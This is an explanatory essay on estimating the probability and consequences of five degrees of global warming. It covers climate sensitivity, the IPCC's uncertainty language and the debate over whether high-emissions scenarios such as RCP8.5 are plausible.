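# Warming above five degrees Celsius and how to forecast climate catastrophe

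## What five degrees of warming means and what determines it

Global warming is the long-term rise in the average temperature of Earth's surface. People have caused nearly all of it since the nineteenth century, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide. The rise so far is about 1.4 degrees Celsius. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) thinks it could reach roughly 2.6 degrees under current policies, as Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported in 2026. Five degrees is much less likely and lies in the tail, or extreme end, of the probability distribution. People still argue about it because damage grows with temperature, and because some writers have claimed that this much warming would end civilisation or even humanity.

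### What the number measures

Climate scientists measure warming from the average temperature for 1850 to 1900, the earliest period with enough thermometer readings to give a global figure. They use it as a stand-in for the climate before industry. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update of the main climate measurements, notes that a little warming probably happened between 1750 and 1850. Some studies use a later baseline, which makes their warming figures smaller. The average for 1995 to 2014 was already about 0.85 degrees above the 1850 to 1900 level, so a projection of 4.15 degrees above the 1995 to 2014 average means about five degrees of warming on the standard baseline.

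The averaging period matters just as much. Hausfather (2026) calculated in *The first month above 2C* that November 2026 was 2.05 degrees above the baseline, beating the previous record by 0.27 degrees and making it the first month above two degrees in data going back to 1940. The first nine months of the year averaged only about 1.47 degrees, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026). Much of the gap comes from El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific in which the ocean releases stored heat to the air. The 2026 El Niño is on course to be the strongest on record.

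To filter out such swings, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses a 20-year average. Allan, Arias and colleagues state in *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, that one year above a given level does not mean the world has reached it. The IPCC dates a crossing to the middle of the 20 years, so observations alone show only where warming stood a decade ago. In POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level*, a 2026 briefing for the UK Parliament, Hayley Fowler and Richard Betts describe one remedy for this delay, which is to combine the past decade's observations with model projections for the next.

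Forster and colleagues instead estimate the warming caused by human activity. It reached 1.37 degrees in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 degrees per decade, which puts 2026 at about 1.4 degrees. Their average of observed warming for 2016 to 2025 is lower, at 1.26 degrees, because the middle of that decade was about five years ago. Adding five years of warming at the current rate also gives about 1.4 degrees.

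Five degrees here refers to long-term warming. Single months and years would reach that level earlier. If the gap between monthly and long-term warming stayed as it was in November 2026, the first five-degree month would come when long-term warming was around 4.4 degrees.

Land also warms much more than the ocean. Forster and colleagues find that land has warmed by 1.81 degrees and the ocean surface by 1.03, and Allan and colleagues expect land to keep warming 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean. Since oceans cover about 71% of the planet, five degrees of global warming would mean between six and seven degrees over land and a little over four at sea. Most people would therefore face more than five degrees of warming. The Arctic would warm by ten degrees or more.

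### Five degrees against past climates

Five degrees is about the difference in global temperature between the coldest point of the last ice age, roughly 20,000 years ago, and the period from 1850 to 1900. The IPCC's 2021 estimate of that difference is about five to seven degrees. At that coldest point, ice sheets kilometres thick covered Canada and Scandinavia, and the sea was some 120 metres lower.

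The comparison with the last ice age shows how large a five-degree change is, but it is a poor guide to the consequences of warming. The planet is already warm and has no ice sheet over Canada left to melt, so five degrees of warming would not necessarily change it as much as five degrees of cooling did. Warming out of the ice age also took thousands of years, whereas at today's rate the planet would warm by five degrees in about 185 years.

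Allan and colleagues estimate, with medium confidence, that the Earth's surface last stayed at least 2.5 degrees above its 1850 to 1900 level more than three million years ago. That is older than the earliest known fossils of the genus *Homo*. No society has ever lived in a five-degree world, so estimates of the harm rely heavily on models and extrapolation.

### From emissions to temperature

Human-caused warming results from four steps, starting with emissions. People released about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, most of it from fossil fuels and industry and about a tenth from clearing land.

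The second link is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Over the past six decades, forests, soils and oceans have absorbed about 56% of each year's emissions, and the rest has stayed in the air. The concentration rose from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to 426.8 in 2025 (潘, 2026, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, citing WMO data). Over the last ten years it has grown by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

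Extra carbon dioxide traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. Radiative forcing, the third link, measures the resulting push on the planet's energy budget in watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity caused a total forcing of 3.10 watts in 2025, relative to 1750, with carbon dioxide accounting for 2.37. Methane, ozone and other gases add more, while aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reflect sunlight and take away almost one watt. Cleaner air therefore exposes some of the warming that pollution had masked. Carbon dioxide's effect diminishes as its concentration rises. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, a little under four watts, so going from 278 to 556 parts per million warms the planet about as much as going from 556 to 1,112.

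Temperature is the last step. The surface warms until it radiates enough heat to balance the forcing, but the ocean slows this warming by absorbing about 91% of the surplus energy. From 2006 to 2025, the planet was still taking in about one watt per square metre more than it gave off.

How much a given forcing warms the planet depends on feedbacks, which are effects of warming that strengthen or weaken it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes another 0.6 degrees through feedbacks, an initial one degree leads to 0.6 more, then 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 2.5 degrees.

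Researchers summarise the climate's response to carbon dioxide in two numbers. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. With an ECS of three degrees, the IPCC's best estimate in 2021, a rise from 278 to 556 parts per million would eventually warm the planet by three degrees, though the last part would take centuries. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled if it rises by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. With a TCR of 1.8 degrees, the same planet would be 1.8 degrees warmer in year 70 and would warm by another 1.2 degrees if carbon dioxide then stayed at that level.

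Transient climate response (TCR) is usually the better guide to warming this century, and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) to warming in the distant future. People often confuse the two, which causes large errors at the high end of the range. For example, an ECS of five degrees does not mean five degrees of warming by 2100.

### Why the warming continues, and why the date matters

Carbon dioxide lasts so long in the air that temperature follows the total ever emitted more closely than it follows any one year's emissions. Forster and colleagues use a central value of 0.45 degrees of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At the 2025 level of emissions, carbon dioxide adds about 0.19 degrees per decade. Other gases and cleaner air account for the rest of the current 0.27 degrees per decade. Halving carbon dioxide emissions would halve its contribution to the rate of warming, but the temperature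 would keep rising.

The same figure can be used to check other claims. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report*, Joeri Rogelj, a co-author of the UNEP study, said that every five years of delay in cutting emissions adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming. At 42 billion tonnes a year, five years of emissions come to 210 billion tonnes, which adds 0.09 degrees from carbon dioxide alone and so supports his claim.

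Under the straight-line rule, reaching five degrees from carbon dioxide alone would take roughly 8,000 billion more tonnes, or about 190 years of emissions at the 2025 level. Other gases would shorten that time, as would a climate more sensitive than the central estimate. The rule is also less reliable so far beyond anything observed.

Once net emissions reach zero (any remaining emissions are matched by removal), two slow processes roughly cancel. The ocean is still warming toward equilibrium, which raises the surface temperature, while land and sea keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers it. The further warming from past emissions, called the zero emissions commitment, has a central estimate close to zero, give or take a few tenths of a degree. To lower the temperature, countries would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

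This is easy to confuse with ECS, which assumes that the CO2 concentration stays fixed. Keeping it fixed would take enough continued emissions to replace the CO2 that land and sea absorb. Claims that a lot of warming is already "in the pipeline" often rest on that assumption, so they apply to a world that keeps emitting.

Cumulative emissions keep growing as long as net emissions stay above zero, so a probability of five degrees means little without a date. If human-caused warming continued at 0.27 degrees per decade, it would reach 3.4 degrees in 2100, 4.7 in 2150, five around 2160 and 8.8 in 2300. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, since nobody expects emissions to hold steady for three centuries, but it shows that warming could pass five degrees without doing so by 2100. The IPCC's end-of-century figures are averages for 2081 to 2100, centred on 2090, so in a fast-warming scenario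 they are several tenths of a degree below the warming in 2100 itself.

### The order of the work, and what "consensus" can mean

A forecaster has three things to estimate, in this order: how likely the necessary emissions are, how the climate would respond to them, and how much harm the resulting temperature would do. The first two combine by multiplication and then addition across the possible emissions paths:

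P(five degrees) = sum over paths of P(path) × P(five degrees, given that path)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a very high emissions path has a 5% chance of happening and a 50% chance of producing five degrees, while an ordinary path has a 95% chance of happening and a 1% chance of producing five degrees. The first contributes 2.5% and the second 0.95%, for a total of about 3.5%. More than a quarter of the risk therefore comes from ordinary emissions and a climate that warms more than expected, which an analysis of only the worst scenario would miss. The probability of harm is then conditional on the temperature. If five degrees carried a one in ten chance of some catastrophe, the chance of reaching that catastrophe by this route would be about 0.35%.

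People who cite "the scientific consensus" on such questions may mean any of three things. The most formal is an IPCC assessment. The panel's authors weigh published research rather than running their own experiments, and governments approve the wording of the summaries line by line. The reports come every six to eight years, and the next is due in around two years. Until then, Forster and colleagues' yearly updates apply the panel's methods to new data. The assessments grade probability and quality of evidence separately, and the grades matter most at the extremes. For ECS, Allan and colleagues give a very likely range of two to five degrees, with high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper one.

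"Consensus" can also mean a survey of experts, which counts individual opinions. Experts who forecast how warm 2100 will be are partly predicting energy policy, on which a cloud specialist has no special authority.

The third meaning is agreement between climate models, which can differ from the first. The models used for the 2021 report had a higher average sensitivity than the panel's best estimate and a wider spread than its very likely range. Allan and colleagues attribute the increase in average sensitivity since the previous generation of models to an amplifying cloud feedback that is about 20% stronger. The panel therefore combined the models with observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity to project temperatures, whereas earlier reports had relied more on the models alone.

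The IPCC has no consensus estimate of the probability of five degrees of warming. Allan and colleagues give a range of 3.3 to 5.7 degrees for 2081 to 2100 under the highest emissions scenario, but they did not assess how likely any scenario is. Any "consensus" probability of five degrees therefore relies on another source for the likelihood of the emissions.

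## How to restate a claim about climate catastrophe and read its stated confidence

A forecaster can only put a probability on a claim that will turn out either true or false. "Global warming will be a disaster" is too vague, because whoever makes the claim can decide afterwards what counts as a disaster. The first step is to replace it with a question that has a set date and that people on both sides would answer the same way once that date arrives.

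### What the question has to fix

A question about warming needs an outcome, a threshold, a date and a baseline. "Will the world warm by five degrees?" has only the outcome and the threshold. "Will the average global surface temperature for 2081 to 2100 be at least five degrees above the 1850 to 1900 average?" has all four, and anyone with the temperature record could answer it in 2101. Small differences in wording change the probability a lot. A later baseline makes five degrees harder to reach, and a deadline of 2300 allows two more centuries of emissions.

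Vague wording also makes the probability attached to a claim harder to interpret. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, give an example from the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC judged a "large abrupt transition" in the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, very unlikely this century. Two readers who agree completely about the ocean might still disagree about that finding if only one of them counts a 30% slowdown over three decades as large and abrupt. Budescu and his colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible before giving its odds.

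The question also needs to state any condition it assumes. A conditional probability takes some of the steps leading to catastrophe as given, while an unconditional one accounts for the chance of every step. In the invented example from the previous section, the chance of catastrophe was 10% with the condition and 0.35% without it, so two people could cite different figures and still agree.

A claim's condition can be an emissions path or a temperature, and the choice changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose global collapse happens only at five degrees or more, with a 20% chance there, and a very high emissions path has a one-in-three chance of leading to five degrees. The chance of collapse given those emissions is then about 7%. Mistaking one figure for the other would misstate the risk by a factor of three. If the world never reaches five degrees, nobody will find out which forecasts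 of the consequences were right.

### Collapse, global catastrophe and extinction

Extinction means no people are left. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest among subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, also counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

One definition of a global catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, or about 830 million people today. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's people over six years, so it falls well short. The five-year window matters a great deal for climate change because much of its harm builds up slowly. If warming caused 20 million extra deaths a year for fifty years, it would kill a billion people, but only 100 million in any five years, or a little over 1% of the population. A forecaster who wants to count slow harm has to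 ask a different question, such as how many extra deaths warming will cause by 2150.

Collapse is about institutions rather than deaths, and it has no agreed definition. In 1988 the anthropologist Joseph Tainter described it as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, which works for studying the Maya but is hard to score forecasts against. A measurable version might be that world output per person falls below half its 2025 level and stays there for twenty years. The restated claim should also make clear whether it concerns one country or the world, since Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991 without a global collapse.

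Some of these outcomes can happen without the others. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without bringing down most governments. Worldwide collapse could in principle kill fewer people than that, but it probably wouldn't, because feeding eight billion people depends on trade and fertiliser. Even if 99% of people died, about 83 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany, so evidence that warming could kill a tenth of humanity is very weak evidence that it could kill everyone.

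### Two claims, line by line

The first example is "unchecked climate change will end civilisation."

- "Unchecked" could mean that governments adopt no further climate policies, or that they have none at all. UNEP's figure of about 2.6 degrees assumes current policies. The IPCC's two highest main scenarios in 2021 assumed a carbon price of zero, and its authors describe them as counterfactuals with less climate policy than business as usual. Using a temperature as the condition avoids the ambiguity.
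- "Climate change" becomes long-term warming above the 1850 to 1900 average. The claim is also about cause, so it needs a comparison. A nuclear war could end civilisation in a two-degree world as well.
- "Will" means 100%. Few people who say it would bet at those odds, so a blank for the probability should take its place.
- "End" needs a deadline and a duration, since a ten-year depression followed by recovery is not an end.
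- "Civilisation" needs a scope, here the whole world, and a measure.

The restated question has two parts. If warming averages at least five degrees over 2081 to 2100, how probable is it that before 2150 world output per person falls below half its 2025 level for at least twenty years? How much less probable would that be at two degrees? Two people who believe the original sentence might answer the first part with 5% and 60%, because the sentence was so vague.

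The second example sounds more reassuring: "the worst case has been ruled out, so catastrophe has been too."

- "The worst case" usually refers to RCP8.5 or its successor SSP5-8.5, very high emissions scenarios that the developers of the 2026 set judge implausible. They are the top of a list of emissions scenarios. The worst climate outcome also depends on how strongly the planet responds.
- "Ruled out" is too strong for "implausible". The IPCC had already called the likelihood of such emissions low in 2021. Its authors added that lower emissions could still produce the same carbon dioxide concentrations if warming weakens the uptake of carbon by land and sea more than the standard calculation assumes.
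- "So" works only if catastrophe requires those emissions. In the invented example from the previous section, the very high path supplied 2.5 of the 3.5 percentage points of risk. Strike it out, give its 5% to the ordinary path, and a 1% chance of five degrees remains. The news would cut the risk by about 70%, which is a lot, but it would not remove it.
- "Catastrophe" may mean five degrees or mass death. If it means mass death, the chance of it at three or four degrees counts too, and dropping a scenario does not change how harmful those temperatures would be.

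A fair restatement has two questions. If emissions stay at or below the highest of the 2026 scenarios, how probable is five degrees of warming by 2100, and how probable is a global catastrophe from warming of any size?

### The IPCC's two scales

Both sides often borrow the IPCC's words, which have fixed meanings. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
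| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" can mean any probability from 66% to 100%, and "unlikely" can mean anything from 0% to 33%.

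To grade the support for a finding, the IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If confidence is sufficient and the evidence allows a probability, it may add a likelihood. Unless the IPCC states otherwise, a likelihood implies high or very high confidence. A low-confidence finding is the best conclusion available from weak evidence. Low confidence does not mean that the finding is probably false or that its opposite is well supported.

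IPCC authors can sometimes describe the same knowledge as either "very likely" with high confidence or "likely" with very high confidence. The second claim is weaker but safer to make. Confidence can also differ between the two ends of a range. Allan and colleagues have only medium confidence in five degrees as the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity, so the estimated chance of a value above it is less certain than the estimated chance of one below the lower end. The IPCC has no rule for turning medium confidence into a number. A forecaster could reasonably treat a 5% tail probability as something like 2% to 10%, but should not adjust it only in the direction that suits their argument.

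IPCC authors do not always apply the system consistently either. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) covers three special reports that followed the 2013–14 assessment. Critics had complained of inconsistent use in that assessment and of unclear distinctions between the scales, but the IPCC had not revised its guidance since 2010.

A "very likely range" is a 90% interval, so up to 10% of the probability lies outside it. If that splits evenly, there is up to a one in twenty chance of a result above the top of the range. People who read the top as a maximum ignore that risk.

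Warming ranges usually depend on an emissions scenario. Allan and colleagues' 90% range of 3.3 to 5.7 degrees for 2081 to 2100 applies only under the highest-emissions scenario. If that scenario had a 2% chance, the chance of the world following it and warming by an amount within the range would be only 1.8%. The IPCC generally doesn't state how likely a scenario is, on the ground that future emissions depend on people's choices, which is a different kind of uncertainty from gaps in knowledge about the climate.

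### Low-likelihood outcomes and storylines

Earlier IPCC reports concentrated on the very likely range. The *Technical Summary* of the 2021 report argues that a full risk assessment must also consider outcomes outside that range, because they may carry the highest risks. For example, a 2% chance of a loss one hundred times the usual size adds more expected harm than a 90% chance of the usual loss.

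The IPCC's term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" is slightly misleading. The corrected IPCC definition covers outcomes whose probability is low or not well known, so the label does not prove that an outcome is improbable. For some of these outcomes, such as long-term sea level rise from unstable Antarctic ice, experts cannot agree on how the system works or which probabilities to use. The IPCC calls this deep uncertainty.

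The IPCC describes such futures with storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold. For its high-warming storylines, it averaged the results of five climate models that warmed by about as much as the top of its very likely range, and of another five that warmed by more. Under the highest emissions, most land outside the tropics warms by more than six degrees by the end of the century in the high-warming models, and the Arctic by more than ten degrees, compared with recent decades. Even under a low-emissions scenario, much of Eurasia and North America warms by another two to three degrees in these models, about 40% more than the best estimate.

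The IPCC uses these storylines without assigning them probabilities. Counting models would not supply a probability, because modelling groups share ideas and code, their models omit some slow processes and tipping points, and nobody chose the set to represent the odds. If ten models in fifty run hot, that does not make a hot world 20% probable. An engineer can still use a storyline to test whether a sea wall would hold. It would be a mistake to read the missing probability as zero, or to think the event probable because the storyline is vivid.

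Some findings about these outcomes give a likelihood only for what would follow if the outcome occurred. The IPCC has medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. If it did collapse, abrupt shifts in regional weather would be very likely. Restating the second finding without the "if" turns it into a forecast of disaster.

### How readers misjudge the words

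Even careful readers tend to misinterpret the likelihood terms. In a 2009 study, Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked them to estimate the probability the IPCC authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could look up the IPCC's conversion table, and others saw a numerical range next to each term.

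| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers' estimates of the probabilities these terms stand for drifted towards 50%, most of all for "very unlikely", the term that matters most for extreme outcomes. The typical reader who saw only the words took it to mean one in three, although it stands for at most 10%. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as below 70% in a sentence about past temperatures. Access to the conversion table helped only a little.

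The wording of the test may explain some of the drift. The researchers had altered four sentences to balance the terms, and some of these had awkward double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same general pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Respondents in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma's 2014 report on the survey for the news site SciDev.Net, 27% of respondents understood the terms as intended, and 40% did when numbers appeared beside them. Budescu told them that people's own views of the climate may have influenced their answers.

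Budescu wants the IPCC to print numbers with every likelihood term and to move its category boundaries closer to ordinary usage. The IPCC accepted the finding that readers misread its terms, but it said including numbers everywhere was impractical and kept the terms for its 2021 report. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing wording. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it, since people who misread a common word seldom notice.

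Forecasters can easily avoid misreading the IPCC's likelihood terms by first replacing each one with its probability range. Misreading them makes remote disasters sound more probable than the IPCC intends and its firmest findings sound less certain.

### Do assessments lean towards caution?

A reader who has the numbers right may still wonder whether scientists exaggerate or understate the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists tend to understate it, because norms of restraint lead them to demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. They call this habit "erring on the side of least drama". Climate sceptics, by contrast, have long accused scientists of alarmism.

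The evidence comes from checking old projections. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release.

The pattern of underestimation is real but inconsistent. Brysse and colleagues also report that the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred. They counted the fast growth of emissions in the 2000s as another underestimate. That example now looks weak, because by 2021 the IPCC placed the fossil emissions of recent decades near the middle of its past scenario ranges.

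The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the case "weak tea". He blames the missed projections on scientists' preference for things they can quantify, and he notes that some researchers were happy to be dramatic. Some extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and in 2008 others predicted imminent global cooling. A scientist who commented on the post as "stefan" replied that such people are exceptions, that bold predictions damage researchers' credibility, and that writing by consensus pulls a text towards what everyone can accept. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) think the IPCC's uncertainty language itself makes its reporting conservative.

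A forecaster does not need to settle the question of motives, which are hard to prove. Schmidt and Brysse's group would both accept that assessments have handled poorly the processes that models could not yet represent. A forecaster can check any published range for this problem by asking which processes the models leave out and whether each would raise or lower the result. For sea level, adding the missing ice loss raised the projections. There is less reason to adjust projections of global temperature, because warming since 1990 has broadly matched those in the second, third and fourth assessments. That record covers only about one degree of warming, though, so the models could still be missing something that matters at four or five degrees.

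## How likely the emissions needed for five degrees are

If the climate responds as scientists expect, five degrees of warming by 2100 would take roughly 8,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That averages more than 100 billion tonnes a year, about two and a half times the 2025 level, though warming from other greenhouse gases would reduce the amount needed somewhat. Whether people could emit that much depends on energy, technology and politics, and most research on the question uses emissions scenarios.

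### How modellers build a scenario

A modelling team starts with a storyline about how many people there will be this century, how rich they will get, how freely countries will trade and what climate policies governments will adopt. The team turns the storyline into numbers and feeds them into an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy and land use together. The model behind RCP8.5 searched for the cheapest way to meet the world's energy demand, given the fuels available and the cost of each technology. The results therefore depend heavily on the cost assumptions. If the team assumes that solar power stays expensive, the cheapest energy mix in the model will use coal instead.

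The output is a path of emissions and land use up to 2100. The team adjusts the start of the path to match measured emissions, then passes it to climate modellers. Large climate models take so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a few paths, and the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) exists partly so that the centres all run the same ones.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the seven scenarios for the project's seventh phase. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They give no probabilities, because estimating them takes methodological choices and subjective judgments on which researchers do not widely agree. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because they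 designed High to be as high as plausible and Very Low to be as low as plausible. They also warn against treating Medium, which extends the policies of 2025, as the most likely future.

The chance that the world follows any exact emissions path is practically zero, so a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that total emissions reach or exceed a scenario's total. Counting scenarios does not give this chance, because modellers write them to explore possibilities. If a scenario's total emissions are higher than those of 90% of published scenarios, the chance of reaching that total is not necessarily 10%.

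The judgment that High is plausible also leaves out damage from climate change. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked modellers to exclude it because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. Well past three degrees of warming, damage would probably slow economic growth and might push governments to act. Both would cut emissions, so High is probably somewhat less likely than it looks.

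### Four generations of the highest scenario

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the highest scenario of each generation using the same emulator, a simple climate model tuned to match the IPCC's assessed evidence.

| Highest scenario | Published | Used in IPCC reports of | Central estimate of warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6 degrees |
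| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 2013–14 | 4.9 degrees |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | 2021–23 | 4.6 degrees |
| CMIP7 High | 2026 | the next assessment | 3.3 degrees |

The "8.5" in the two middle names is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. People sometimes mistake it for a temperature.

Total emissions explain most of the drop. Between 2024 and 2100, people emit about 7,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in SSP5-8.5 and about 3,820 billion in High. Annual emissions in 2100 are 126 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 55 billion in High. From the totals, the straight-line rule gives 3.4 degrees of further warming in SSP5-8.5 and 1.7 in High. Adding the 1.3 degrees reached by the start of 2024 gives about 4.7 and 3.0 degrees, close to the emulator's results.

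None of the four scenarios reaches five degrees in its central estimate. For the High scenario to reach five degrees by 2100, warming after 2024 would have to be 3.7 degrees, nearly twice the central estimate of 2.0.

The older totals depended on coal. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow income growth, limited trade in energy and technology, and energy efficiency improving by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. Energy demand almost triples. As easily accessible oil runs short, people make liquid fuel from coal, and coal use grows almost tenfold. Other researchers put the increase at five or 6.5 times. Different starting years probably explain much of the gap. World coal use grew by nearly 50% in the 2000s, so a tenfold rise from 2000 is about a 6.7-fold rise from 2010.

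SSP5-8.5 reaches similar emissions with a smaller population that becomes very rich by burning fossil fuels. Its storyline, SSP5, is the only one of the five in that generation of scenarios that could produce emissions that high.

Global coal use has been roughly flat since 2013, and the world now invests more than $2 trillion a year in clean energy. Riahi and colleagues assumed that the cost of renewables would fall by less than 10% each time capacity doubled, but the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20% or more per doubling. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge SSP5-8.5 implausible because of falling renewable costs, new climate policies and recent emissions trends.

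The High scenario still requires a lot to go wrong. In its storyline, nationalism resurges, countries put up trade barriers, and national and international climate policy collapses. Clean technology also gets cheaper more slowly, perhaps because the materials for batteries and turbines become scarce. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's.

The total for High also fell while the teams were finishing it. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) lists fossil carbon dioxide up to 2100 as 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5, 4,349 in the April 2026 placeholder version of High and 3,438 in the final version. The last figure is lower than Hausfather's 3,820 mainly because it leaves out land clearing. Estimates of High's warming in 2100 stayed at about 3.3 degrees, so other gases or changes in the calculation presumably offset the drop in carbon dioxide.

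### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that energy modellers picked to represent the range of published scenarios, because climate modellers needed new inputs before complete storylines could be written. The energy modellers promised the storylines for later. Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that they arrived in 2017, about five years late. Until then, RCP8.5 was the only one of the four that modellers had produced without any climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to show a world that did nothing about climate change.

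The developers of RCP8.5 chose it as a high case, at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. But Riahi and colleagues also called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", and hundreds of papers repeated the "business as usual" label after the IPCC's 2013 report. Riahi later told Hausfather that the passage should have been clearer.

Early data seemed to support the label, because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Glen Peters, who studies emissions trends, told Hausfather that this was weak evidence because every scenario starts from the same base year, so at first the world looks on track for all of them.

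Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design both the old and the new scenarios, gave Hausfather a reason to expect lower emissions. A forcing of 8.5 watts requires several extremes together, such as high population growth and heavy use of coal, while many ordinary combinations lead to six or seven watts. For example, with invented numbers, if rapid population growth, a return to coal and slow technological progress each had a one in four chance and were unrelated, the chance of all three would be one in 64. Real trends are related, so the true odds would be higher, but the middle of the range would still be more likely than the top.

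Readers of a 2010s study that predicts some harm "under business as usual" should therefore check which scenario it used. If it used RCP8.5, the result may still be a sound estimate of what happens at four or five degrees, but it is not evidence that the world is heading for that much warming.

### The argument over retiring it

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the first detailed criticism of RCP8.5 and similar scenarios in 2017. They argued that a fivefold rise in coal use would be unprecedented and might require more coal than people can recover. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they called such scenarios "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020 Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and that it was becoming less plausible every year.

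The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that RCP8.5 was never plausible, because it needs five times the world's proven coal reserves. Liebreich agrees in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, and thinks that many of the roughly 105,000 papers mentioning the scenario, perhaps most, used it inappropriately.

The reserves argument is weaker than it sounds. Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract profitably at today's prices with today's technology, and they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite estimates that proven reserves of all fossil fuels would release 2,866 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and proven plus probable reserves 8,032 billion. By Pielke's totals both SSP5-8.5 and the final version of High fall between those figures, so a strict test against proven reserves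 would exclude High too. (The test is harsher for coal on its own, which is where RCP8.5 needs most of the increase.)

A better objection is that few people would pay to mine ever more difficult coal deposits when wind and solar power are cheap, but they were not cheap in 2011. In 2008, Pielke and two co-authors had argued that scenario builders were relying on too much "spontaneous" decarbonisation, an assumption they called "optimistic at best". Since Pielke, who later criticised RCP8.5, thought the scenarios of the day were too hopeful, it is hard to believe that RCP8.5 was obviously impossible at the time, though it was already unlikely.

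Defenders of the scenario mostly argue that it is useful for testing risk. In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), Gavin Schmidt points out that a climate model responds to greenhouse gases regardless of the economic assumptions behind them. The IPCC's 2021 report described the world at three and four degrees by averaging models that had reached those levels, and in practice enough models got that far only under SSP5-8.5. High emissions also make the effects of warming easier to separate from natural variation. Schmidt also notes that when researchers ran ice sheet models with RCP8.5, none of them melted Greenland as fast as it was already melting. If the ice models respond too slowly, running them with too much warming could produce a more realistic result.

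That last argument is the least convincing. Two errors might cancel, but nobody can know by how much, and it would be better to fix the ice models. UnHerd reported Pielke's answer to the general argument as "Two wrongs don't make a right". The case for using extreme scenarios to learn what four degrees would do is much stronger, and Pielke accepts it. He wrote in a comment under Schmidt's post that exploratory extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate scientific uses.

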